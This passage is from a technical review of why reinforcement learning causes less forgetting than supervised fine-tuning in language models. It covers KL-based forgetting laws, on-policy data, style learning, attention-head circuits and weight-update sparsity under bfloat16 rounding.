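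An RL run that fully masters this task therefore ends between 0.69 and 0.92 nats from the start. That is much closer than SFT on B, though it is not the minimum. So RL can stay fairly close to the starting model and still lose most of the variety among the model's correct answers.

None of this explains why a small change on the training prompts would protect answers to unrelated prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack a mechanistic account of this.

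### A model with old and new behavior

Chen and colleagues include the old behavior in their explanation. They start from the puzzle of why RL doesn't forget more than SFT, as the two objectives might suggest it would. SFT minimizes forward KL, which heavily penalizes a model for missing any part of its target, while RL minimizes reverse KL, which lets the model concentrate on one part.

To see when this happens, they replaced the language model with a distribution over points on a line. The target has two Gaussian humps, an old one centered at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new one centered at 3.5 with 25%. The SFT-like method trains on samples from the new hump, and the RL-like method trains on samples from the model. Gain is the change in the model's overlap with the new hump, and drop is the change in its overlap with the old one, each on a scale from zero to one.

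In one version, the model has a single hump, which starts near the old one. By the time the model had gained 0.9 on the new hump, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under the SFT-like method and 0.70 under the RL-like method. The RL-like method forgets more here because a single hump can't be in two places, and this method moves it over more completely.

In the other version, the model starts with two humps, one near the old target and a smaller one at 0.5. The RL-like method moved the smaller hump to the new target and left the other mostly in place. The SFT-like method stretched the smaller hump and then took probability from the hump near the old target, which lost 0.12 of its overlap for the same gain of 0.9. A learning rate 15 times lower prevented this loss, but the model failed to learn the new target.

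Chen and colleagues argue that a language model, with its many existing behaviors, is more like the two-hump version. But even in that version, the RL-like method began to forget when they moved the new target further from the model's second hump. The advantage therefore depends on the model already having a behavior fairly close to the new one.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved versions of these results. The main point is easiest to see when the old and new humps don't overlap. Let $w$ be the share of probability that the model gives to old behavior, and $w^*$ the share in the target. If both humps already have the right shape, the two losses are

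$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forward KL, new data only:}\quad & -\ln(1-w) \\
\text{reverse KL, full target:}\quad & w\ln\frac{w}{w^*} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{1-w^*}
\end{aligned}
$$

The forward KL loss is lowest at $w = 0$, where the old behavior is gone, while the reverse KL loss is lowest at $w = w^*$. But the two losses also have different targets, since the RL target includes the old behavior and the SFT data do not. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT examples are old ones, SFT keeps exactly that share.

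Part of RL's advantage in this model therefore comes from its target including the old behavior. In real training, a KL penalty toward the starting model would add the old behavior to the target. If that were the main reason RL forgets less, removing the penalty should cause much more forgetting.

### Which part of RL matters?

Chen and colleagues trained models using GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The trade-off between gain and drop was similar with and without the penalty, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their main runs.

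Lai and colleagues got a more mixed result on their sequence of seven image tasks. GRPO's final average accuracy was 59.5% without the penalty and 60.0% with it. But without the penalty, training became unstable on the later tasks, and the researchers had to restart from earlier checkpoints several times. General ability also suffered when the model reasoned before answering. Its score on POPE, the test for reporting objects that are not in a picture, was 74.2% without the penalty and 88.5% with it. The penalty is therefore not the main reason RL retains earlier tasks, but it may protect some other abilities.

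Lai and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning protects earlier skills. GRPO averaged 59.4% without it, so written reasoning was not essential either.

RL also differs from SFT by lowering the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the four methods from their two-by-two design on the chemistry task. GRPO retained about as much prior behavior as 1–0 Reinforce, which trains only on the model's own correct answers. SimPO, which contrasts correct and incorrect answers from outside sources, forgot about as much as SFT. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

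The similarity between GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce is not very surprising, because subtracting a group's average score makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction. The SimPO result is better evidence, because pushing down wrong answers did not prevent forgetting when the answers came from outside the model.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with REINFORCE, a classical RL method that multiplies each update by the raw score instead of an advantage. On general knowledge and Countdown, it caused no average drop in either of their larger models. But it also learned less, and on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B gained only 7.5 points with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO. On instruction following, REINFORCE gained less than GRPO in both models and also forgot more. Llama dropped 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, while Qwen dropped 2.9 and 0.2. All four drops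 are still well below those of SFT, which supports the view that on-policy data is the main reason RL forgets less, but the details of the RL algorithm seem to matter too.

### SFT on better-chosen answers

If forgetting depends on the source of the answers, SFT should also cause little forgetting when it uses answers the model wrote itself. Chen and colleagues tested this with Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the data and then trains on the correct ones. On instruction following and general knowledge, two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. In another experiment, they saved the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. This produced slightly smaller gains than GRPO and slightly more forgetting.

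Shenfeld and colleagues went further in a toy experiment they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothing. On the digit task, any digit with the right parity counted as correct, so the network could answer with any even digit for a picture of a 4.

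For SFT, they had to choose which correct digit to use as the label. One version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. SFT on either set of labels caused more forgetting than RL. They then computed "oracle" labels, drawn from the distribution closest to the starting network's among those that are always correct. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL.

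A possible reason, suggested by the four-answer example, is that RL tends to overshoot the closest solution by favoring whichever correct answer is already most common, while the oracle labels are chosen to match that solution. Shenfeld and colleagues also used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained network. The SFT network matched the RL network on both tasks, within noise. So in this setting, SFT with the right labels can forget as little as RL.

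In language models, Self-SFT does not fit this account. It trains on correct answers that the starting model wrote, which is almost exactly the filtered distribution in the lemma, so it should lead the model to the closest solution. But on general knowledge, it made both small models forget slightly more than ordinary SFT did. Chen and colleagues also found that Self-SFT moved models much further from the starting model than GRPO did.

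A likely explanation is that the models learned the particular answers in the training set, not just the distribution behind them. The set had at most five sampled answers per prompt, and the models went through it twice at a fairly high learning rate, so they could have learned those answers too strongly. New samples would correct for this, which may be why Iterative-SFT did better. If so, on-policy data help partly by keeping training from overshooting, an effect the lemma does not describe.

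### Does RL forget less because its updates are smaller?

Lai and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on the size of RL's updates. They define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as

$$
R(g) = g^{\top} F\, g,
$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix of the old tasks, estimates how strongly each change in the weights would affect the model's answers on those tasks. Under several technical assumptions, they show that the average risks of RL and SFT are related by

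$$
\mathbb{E}\big[R(g_{\text{RL}})\big] = \text{Var}(r)\, R(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \text{error}.
$$

A right-or-wrong score with success rate $s$ has variance $s(1-s)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when the model is right half the time, and falls to 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time. An RL update would therefore carry at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update, and even less on prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

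This explanation has several problems. The theorem covers a single update, and a run can make up for small updates by taking more of them or using a higher learning rate. The result also doesn't fit standard GRPO, the method that did best in Lai and colleagues' experiments, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels the variance term.

The ablations are also evidence against the explanation based on reward variance. 1–0 Reinforce multiplies each update by one or zero, so the equivalent factor is $s$ instead of $s(1-s)$. At a success rate of 90%, that makes the risk ten times higher. Yet Shenfeld and colleagues found that 1–0 Reinforce forgot about as little as GRPO. Chen and colleagues also cite their REINFORCE results against this explanation. Smaller updates may still contribute to RL's stability, but reward variance doesn't seem to be the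 main cause.

### Changing only who writes the answers

Comparisons of RL and SFT change several things at once. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) varied only who wrote the training answers. It used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher wrote the answers in one condition, and the student wrote them in the other. In both, the teacher supplied target probabilities for every token, and the other training settings were the same.

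The main students were one-billion-parameter Llama models, which learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from eight-billion-parameter teachers. The researchers tried two learning rates and both directions of KL divergence between student and teacher, and measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks.

On-policy answers gave no consistent protection against forgetting. At the lower learning rate, average scores on the seven benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points regardless of who wrote the answers. In a more detailed comparison on Countdown, students forgot slightly less with the teacher's answers than with their own at nearly every learning rate. On-policy answers did help students solve harder versions of Countdown.

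These results are strong evidence that training a model on its own outputs is not enough to prevent forgetting. They don't refute the lemma, because the student was learning to match a teacher, whereas in RL with a right-or-wrong score, the target is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed.

*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes this distinction mathematically for SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees extra context, such as a worked solution. It compares the trained model with whichever policy of equal success rate is closest to the starting model, and identifies the extra KL divergence that comes from matching the teacher. With on-policy sampling, the model trains on partial answers it wrote itself, but it learns from the teacher what to write next.

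A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) supports a larger role for on-policy data. An SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance, while a model trained by on-policy distillation retained 95%. By one measure, the two models' outputs had drifted by almost exactly the same amount. If that holds more widely, on-policy data can reduce forgetting without keeping the model closer to its start. But more controlled experiments by Piskorz and colleagues found no such benefit.

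The experiments suggest that on-policy sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing forgetting. The oracle labels prevented forgetting without it, and distillation at a high learning rate caused forgetting despite it. RL with a right-or-wrong score provides both a target close to what the model already does and new samples as the model changes.

### Learning the style of correct answers

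An outside example can be correct and still differ from what the model would write. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" all answer the same question. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask whether learning a teacher's preferred wording can by itself cause errors on an old task.

The analysis uses a simple linear model that chooses between two meanings, such as yes and no, each with several possible wordings. For each prompt, which is a list of numbers, the model scores every wording and answers with the highest-scoring one. The same rule determines the correct meaning in every task, but the tasks differ in their typical prompts and in which wordings the teacher prefers.

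Mathematically, each update has a part that affects meaning and a part that affects style. For the same model and prompt, the meaning parts of the SFT and RL updates point in the same direction. RL's equals SFT's multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the correct meaning, so RL learns more slowly. The style parts differ because SFT learns the teacher's preference among wordings, while RL gives all correct wordings the same reward. If the model starts with no preference among wordings, RL with exact gradients therefore never creates one.

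This can cause errors if, for example, the teacher always writes "yes" the same way but spreads "no" evenly over six wordings. SFT then raises the score of the teacher's "yes" wording more than that of any single "no" wording, especially on prompts that resemble the new task's average prompt. On some prompts where "no" is correct by a small margin, that "yes" wording can then score highest, so the model answers wrongly even though every example it learned from was right.

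Liang and colleagues prove that when a model starts out perfect on the old task, SFT causes errors on both the old and new tasks for part of training, while RL causes none. The proof assumes exact average updates, a new task whose average prompt is not zero, and a teacher whose preference is stronger for one meaning than the other. The SFT errors disappear if training continues long enough with small steps.

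In simulations of eight successive tasks with only 25 prompts each, RL still forgot less than SFT at every learning rate, although its retention was no longer perfect. With exact average updates, the gap disappeared if the teachers had no preferred wording or if the average prompt was zero. This is good evidence that the teachers' preferred wording causes the forgetting in this model.

However, a real language model starts with preferences, and RL strengthens the wording it already favors, as the four-answer example showed. That may do less damage than learning new wording, but the theorem does not cover models that start with preferences.

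In language models, style may explain part of the forgetting that SFT causes on some tasks, but it can't explain all of it. Self-SFT, which keeps the model's own wording, caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT on instruction following, as the style account predicts, but not on general knowledge. Piskorz and colleagues found that combining on-policy answers with reverse KL made the student pick up less of the teacher's style but did not consistently reduce forgetting.

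## Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose what they call an empirical forgetting law: the further training moves a model's answers on the new task, the more it forgets on other tasks. Their measure of distance is forward KL from the starting model, averaged over prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$
\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big]\Big)
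$$

Here $f$ is a rising curve fitted to data, and the same curve should hold for RL and SFT. If it does, developers could estimate forgetting during training without testing old abilities, of which a language model has too many to list.

The surprising part is that new-task prompts should be enough. On old-task prompts, a link between KL and forgetting follows almost from the definitions. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if a model had fully learned an old task, forward KL on that task's data equals the rise in its loss there. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a similar limit for test scores between zero and one:

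$$
|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old task}}\Big[\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))}\Big]
$$

A reverse KL of 0.02 on every old prompt can therefore change the score by at most 20 percentage points. At a reverse KL of 0.5, the limit is 100 points, so any change in score is possible. Neither result covers new-task prompts, so evidence for the law has to come from experiments.

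### The ParityMNIST experiment

The main evidence comes from the earlier toy experiment with digits and clothing, whose digit task Shenfeld and colleagues call ParityMNIST. The experiment had five steps:

1. They built a three-layer network that takes the 784 pixels of a picture plus one extra number, +1 for a digit and −1 for an item of clothing. The network has ten outputs, which both tasks share.
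2. They pretrained it on 500 pictures of each kind. The label for each digit was a random digit of the right parity, so the network began with several correct answers to every picture.
3. They trained it further on digits alone, using GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, SFT on two arbitrary sets of labels, and SFT on the oracle labels.
4. They repeated this with 15 learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes through the data. Counting checkpoints saved partway through training, this gave about 500 models per method.
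5. For each model, they compared the loss of accuracy on clothing with the forward KL on digits.

The points for RL and SFT fell along a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The two arbitrary sets of SFT labels led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their points lay on the same curve.

In language models the fit was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the residuals average zero. That is weak evidence, because residuals average zero in any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term. The remaining 29% of the variance could be noise or something that KL doesn't capture.

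They also tested other possible predictors in the toy network:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (how much probability moved between answers) | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Weight change, L2 weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
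| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

Many of the models are checkpoints from the same runs, and almost any measure of change grows as a run goes on, so some correlation with forgetting is expected. But weight change also grows during training and predicts forgetting much less well than KL does, so this growth can't fully explain why KL predicts forgetting well.

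Of the weaker predictors, the Fisher-weighted distance is the most informative. It uses data from the old task to weight parameter changes by how much they should matter for that task, much like the forgetting risk that Lai and colleagues define. For very small changes, it is closely related to KL on the old task. Its $R^2$ of 0.58 suggests that this approximation becomes inaccurate over a full training run.

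### Forward or reverse KL?

The law uses forward KL, but the theorem about where RL converges concerns reverse KL. The two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a prompt from $z$ to $\alpha$. As *Denser ≠ Better* shows, the smallest possible forward KL is then

$$
z\ln\frac{z}{\alpha} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha}.
$$

The model reaches this minimum by keeping the relative probabilities among its correct answers, and among its wrong ones, unchanged. This policy also has the smallest reverse KL for that success rate, so the same solution is closest in both directions. The oracle labels, which Shenfeld and colleagues define with forward KL, therefore follow the same distribution as the filtered answers in the lemma.

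However, forward and reverse KL give different distances from the starting model to the other solutions. In the earlier four-answer example, a model that gives only answer A has a reverse KL of 0.92 nats and an infinite forward KL. RL with small steps moves toward that model. At a success rate of 99%, the RL-trained model's forward KL is about 1.80 nats, compared with 1.61 for the closest policy. So a proof that RL keeps reverse KL small would not show that it keeps forward KL small.

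Forward KL also increases when a model stops making mistakes. If the model starts at a success rate of 50%, later improving from 99% to 99.9% adds at least 1.1 nats, even if nothing else about its outputs changes. It is unclear why this should harm unrelated abilities. One possibility is that removing the last few errors takes large changes to the weights. But then KL would be tracking the size of those changes, and the theorem would not explain the law.

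The toy experiment doesn't settle which direction matters, since the two fits differ by only 0.03. *Denser ≠ Better* relies on the law to connect its theory to forgetting. It assumes the law holds and calls this assumption an "empirical bridge".

### Tests in other language models

Khan and colleagues found support for the law. Their method, TMS, is a form of SFT in which many of the training answers come from checkpoints of an earlier training run. They compared it with RL and several kinds of SFT, and methods with higher KL from the starting model on new-task prompts tended to forget more. GRPO and TMS both had low KL and forgot little. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy on a set of science questions fell by 30.9 points after ordinary SFT, 1.0 after TMS and 0.3 after GRPO. These results support using KL to distinguish methods that forget little from those that forget a lot, but they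 are weaker evidence that KL can rank two runs that both forget a lot.

Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. They estimated KL from 100 examples per task. Each cell below gives the KL, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points:

| Starting model | New task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
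| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Instruction following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. But in four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less.

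KL values are also hard to compare across tasks. GRPO on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 with no average drop, while Self-SFT on general knowledge gave the Qwen model a KL of only 3.0 with a drop of 14 points. The KL of a whole answer is summed over its tokens, so tasks that need long answers probably give larger values. The correlation of 0.52 therefore somewhat understates how well the law holds. When the correlation is calculated separately for each task from the same data, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. However, most of that correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT, and each figure is based on only six models.

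The law did worse in a test by Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained 7B and 8B models on documents, either invented news articles or biomedical texts, and measured KL per token, which reduces the problem of answer length. These are the correlations between KL on the training domain and forgetting on two other tests:

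| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each of these correlations is based on about six runs, and none is clearly different from zero. They are therefore weak evidence of a negative relationship, but they show that a few ordinary fine-tuning runs may not reveal the law. None of the runs used RL, so the data lacked the contrast between RL and supervised fine-tuning that accounts for much of the correlation in other studies.

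Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the skills that had improved most during the original post-training, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, declined the most. Across tests, the correlation between the earlier improvement and the later decline was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. A single KL value can't show which skills are at risk, even if it predicts the average decline well.

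The timing of the measurement matters too. *CRAFT* (2026) describes a method that trains small add-on interventions for successive tasks and merges related ones. Among 11 tasks, those with a higher KL caused less forgetting (rank correlation −0.65), because the method measures KL before merging and then gives less weight to tasks that have drifted further. The law concerns the finished model, so this result doesn't contradict it, but KL measured partway through a training pipeline can be misleading.

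### Other warning signs

Joshi and colleagues looked for a way to detect forgetting during training without testing old abilities. They compared SFT and self-distillation runs with heavy forgetting to runs with little. In each run, they tracked the loss on the new task and how far the weights had moved, measured by the sum of the changes (L1), their root sum of squares (L2) and the largest single change (L∞), both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the weights. None of these measures noticeably separated the two groups.

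The result for weight distance agrees with the toy experiment, where weight changes were also poor predictors of forgetting. A small weight change in a direction the old tasks use may do more harm than a large change in a direction they don't. Joshi and colleagues did not list KL among their signals, so their result isn't evidence against the law.

New-task loss on held-out examples can give a late warning of forgetting. A rise in this loss is a standard sign of overfitting, and Khan and colleagues propose using it as a sign of forgetting too. In one of their SFT runs on mathematics, the held-out loss fell until step 1,000 and then rose. Accuracy on the separate science questions fell from 66.9% to 45.2% over the whole run, but it had already reached 52.3% at step 1,000, so about two thirds of the forgetting happened before the loss began to rise.

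Joshi and colleagues recommend testing a few old abilities directly instead. In their science runs, losses on most of the nine abilities they measured rose and fell together. They therefore chose training settings using only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests. On two further tasks, this led to the same choices as testing all nine. Correlated losses also help explain how one number such as KL can predict average forgetting.

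### What changes inside the network?

A model's outputs can change a lot while its internal processing stays mostly the same, or the reverse. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. This similarity measure is largely unaffected by changes that shift all the paragraphs together.

In the toy experiment, activation change predicted forgetting poorly, which seems to conflict with the Wikipedia result. But the toy experiment measured how far activations moved, including shifts that leave the relations between inputs intact. The Wikipedia result compares models at only one level of new-task accuracy, so it can't show that representation similarity predicts forgetting in general.

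A model's internal representations can change somewhat without forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured how much a model's representations of things it already knew moved during training. They moved by about 11% under SFT and 5% under self-distillation. A movement of about 5% appeared in every condition, including one without forgetting, and the study attributes it to learning the task format.

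*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in a Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct model trained on science questions. To find the heads that matter, the researchers gave the model pairs of chemistry questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule. For each head, they learned a switch that replaces the head's activity on one question with its activity on the other. They then searched for a small set of switches that changes the model's answer in the expected way. The heads these switches control form a circuit.

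The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. After SFT the circuit had about 265 heads, including 52% of the original ones. After RL it had about 296, including 68% of the original ones. The gap was similar in the runs that scored highest on the new task, where SFT kept 59.0% of the original heads and RL kept 72.5% after two passes through the data.

Much of this overlap would be expected by chance. The model has 576 heads, so a random choice of 265 heads would include about 46% of the original circuit, and a random choice of 296 about 51%. The SFT result is barely above chance. Part of the difference might also come from the search, since the study doesn't report how similar the results of two searches on the same model would be.

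The design has other limits. The RL model started from the SFT model, so the two methods did not begin at the same point, and RL may have restored some heads that SFT had displaced. The circuits come from chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so they don't directly show what happened to common sense or coding. The study also covers only one model and leaves out the layers between the attention heads, though those layers hold a large share of the weights.

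Its most relevant finding for the law is that the RL model forgot less than the SFT model, despite having a larger KL from the starting model. The researchers measured KL on the old tasks, where its link to forgetting should be closest. One explanation is that KL counts every change in the output, including changes of wording that leave the answer correct.

### Is KL a cause, a correlate or a rough gauge?

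Two results from Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that distance from the starting model may play a causal role in forgetting. SFT on the oracle labels, which they chose to minimize KL, caused the least forgetting. In the toy network, they also compared each training step with the direction that would raise the loss on clothing fastest. Steps that changed the digit answers more, as measured by KL, tended to point further in that direction.

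Neither result isolates the effect of KL, because the oracle labels also change what the network learns and the comparison of steps is a correlation. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested more directly whether reducing KL reduces forgetting, by penalizing it during training on news articles. In Qwen 2.5 3B, ordinary fine-tuning cut the mathematics score from 37.2% to 23.9%. The penalty kept it at 36.2%, but the model also learned less of the news. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it.

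A large KL on the new task is not enough to cause forgetting. Suppose we train one of two copies of a model heavily on chemistry, then add a switch that sends chemistry questions to the trained copy and everything else to the original. KL on chemistry could be very large, but the combined system would forget nothing outside chemistry. In a real network, the same weights serve many tasks, so an update that changes the chemistry answers often changes others as well. New-task KL and forgetting are both effects of that update, and how closely they correlate depends on how much the tasks share.

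KL is therefore a rough gauge of forgetting. It is most useful for comparing runs on the same task, especially when the runs differ as much as RL and SFT usually do. It is much less reliable for ranking similar runs or comparing different tasks, and a low KL on mathematics problems is weak evidence that the model has kept abilities or behavior that nobody has tested.

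## Does reinforcement learning change only a few parameters?

One possible reason RL forgets less than SFT is that it changes fewer of a model's weights. Researchers test this by measuring update sparsity, the share of weights that a training stage leaves unchanged. Update sparsity is usually much higher after RL than after SFT, but it also depends on the learning rate and on how the computer rounds numbers.

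### Counting unchanged weights

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by at most 0.00001. After RL, 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after SFT. They suggested that this might be why RL preserves more of a model's earlier abilities.

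They counted direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods such as KTO as RL, even though these methods don't sample new answers. For the four models whose training did sample new answers, the range was 68.5% to 86.0%.

A fixed tolerance can miss real changes. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, for example, counts as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the count with a much smaller tolerance, some of the figures fell sharply. PPO and PRIME in the table are RL methods that, like GRPO, sample new answers:

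| Trained model | Method | Unchanged within 0.00001 (%) | Unchanged within 0.00000001 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Eurus 2 7B | PRIME | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a weight as unchanged only if it moved by no more than 0.1% of its own size. For weights in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that most developers use, this means the stored values must be identical. By this stricter count, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Two of the models started from the same Qwen3 14B base model and reached similar accuracy in mathematics. RL left 68.3% of the weights unchanged in one, and SFT left 18.8% unchanged in the other. RL still changed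 fewer weights than SFT, but the gap was smaller than the first count suggested.

### Which weights change?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed a similar share of weights in nearly every layer, rather than changing only a few layers. Layer normalization, a small component that rescales the numbers passing between layers, was the exception and hardly changed.

The changes to weight matrices also had nearly full rank, averaging between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. A sparse change can still have full rank. For example, changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of its entries, but the change has full rank. High rank isn't specific to RL, because Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes with every method they tested, including SFT.

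Mukherjee and colleagues then asked whether the changed weights were enough to reproduce the result of training. They trained a model normally and noted which weights had changed. Then they returned to the starting model and trained it again on the same data with the same settings, but froze all the other weights. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME:

| Method | Average score, all weights trained (%) | Average score, subset trained (%) | Weights that agree within 0.00001 (%) |
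|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 41.9 | 94.0 |
| PRIME | 69.8 | 72.2 | 90.5 |

The scores show that training could succeed without updating the frozen weights. These weights match almost by construction, which inflates the agreement between the two models' weights. If the experiment froze about as many weights as had stayed the same in the released models, only about 60% to 70% of the trainable weights ended up with the same values in both models.

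All the weights agreed within a looser tolerance of 0.0001. But at the learning rate in these runs, 0.0000005, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied only the random seed, about 61% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. With different data, seeds and algorithms, the overlap was more than twice that expected by chance. The starting model therefore partly determines which weights change.

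### Sparse SFT and dense preference training

To find out whether the sparsity comes from RL itself, Mukherjee and colleagues looked at how familiar the training answers were to the model. Familiar answers are ones that the model would already be fairly likely to write:

| Training | Answers | Unchanged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Familiar | 91.2 |
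| The same with new answers sampled repeatedly | Familiar | 69.4 |
| DPO after SFT on similar data, Tülu 3 8B | Familiar | 81.4 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | Unfamiliar | 6.8 |
| DPO without SFT on similar data, Zephyr 7B | Unfamiliar | 7.7 |

SFT updates can therefore be as sparse as RL updates, and preference training updates can be as dense as those of ordinary SFT. A KL penalty toward the starting model made little difference to sparsity. In a GRPO experiment, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

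Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that familiar data are a main cause of sparsity. This fits the evidence that RL stays close to answers the model already gives. However, several of the models they compared came from different developers, who may have used different learning rates and numbers of steps, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

### How rounding hides small changes

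Shenfeld and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the sparsity in their own experiments, which was the limited precision of the bfloat16 format they had trained in. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared.

A bfloat16 number has seven bits for its fraction, so it can take only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. The stored value changes only once the weight has moved more than half that distance, about 0.000061.

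The size of each step depends mostly on the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so a step is roughly as large as the learning rate even when the gradient is small. At a learning rate of 0.000001, it takes about 61 steps in the same direction to change the stored value of a weight near 0.02. At 0.00001, it takes about six.

This assumes that the training program keeps a master copy of the weights in float32 and rounds only the copy it uses to compute answers. Small steps can then add up in the master copy. If the program stores the weights only in bfloat16, rounding cancels each small step before the next one, and a weight may never move. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* explains that such training needs higher learning rates to make up for the lost steps.

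RL is usually trained with a lower learning rate than SFT. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes this to RL's sensitivity to large updates. In its experiments, GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Suppose both methods push every weight steadily in one direction for 100 steps, RL at a learning rate of 0.000001 and SFT at 0.00001. Under RL, each weight moves by 0.0001, which changes its stored value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.03. Under SFT, each weight moves by 0.001, which is enough to change the stored value of any weight smaller than 0.5. The SFT update would look much denser even though both methods pushed on the same weights.

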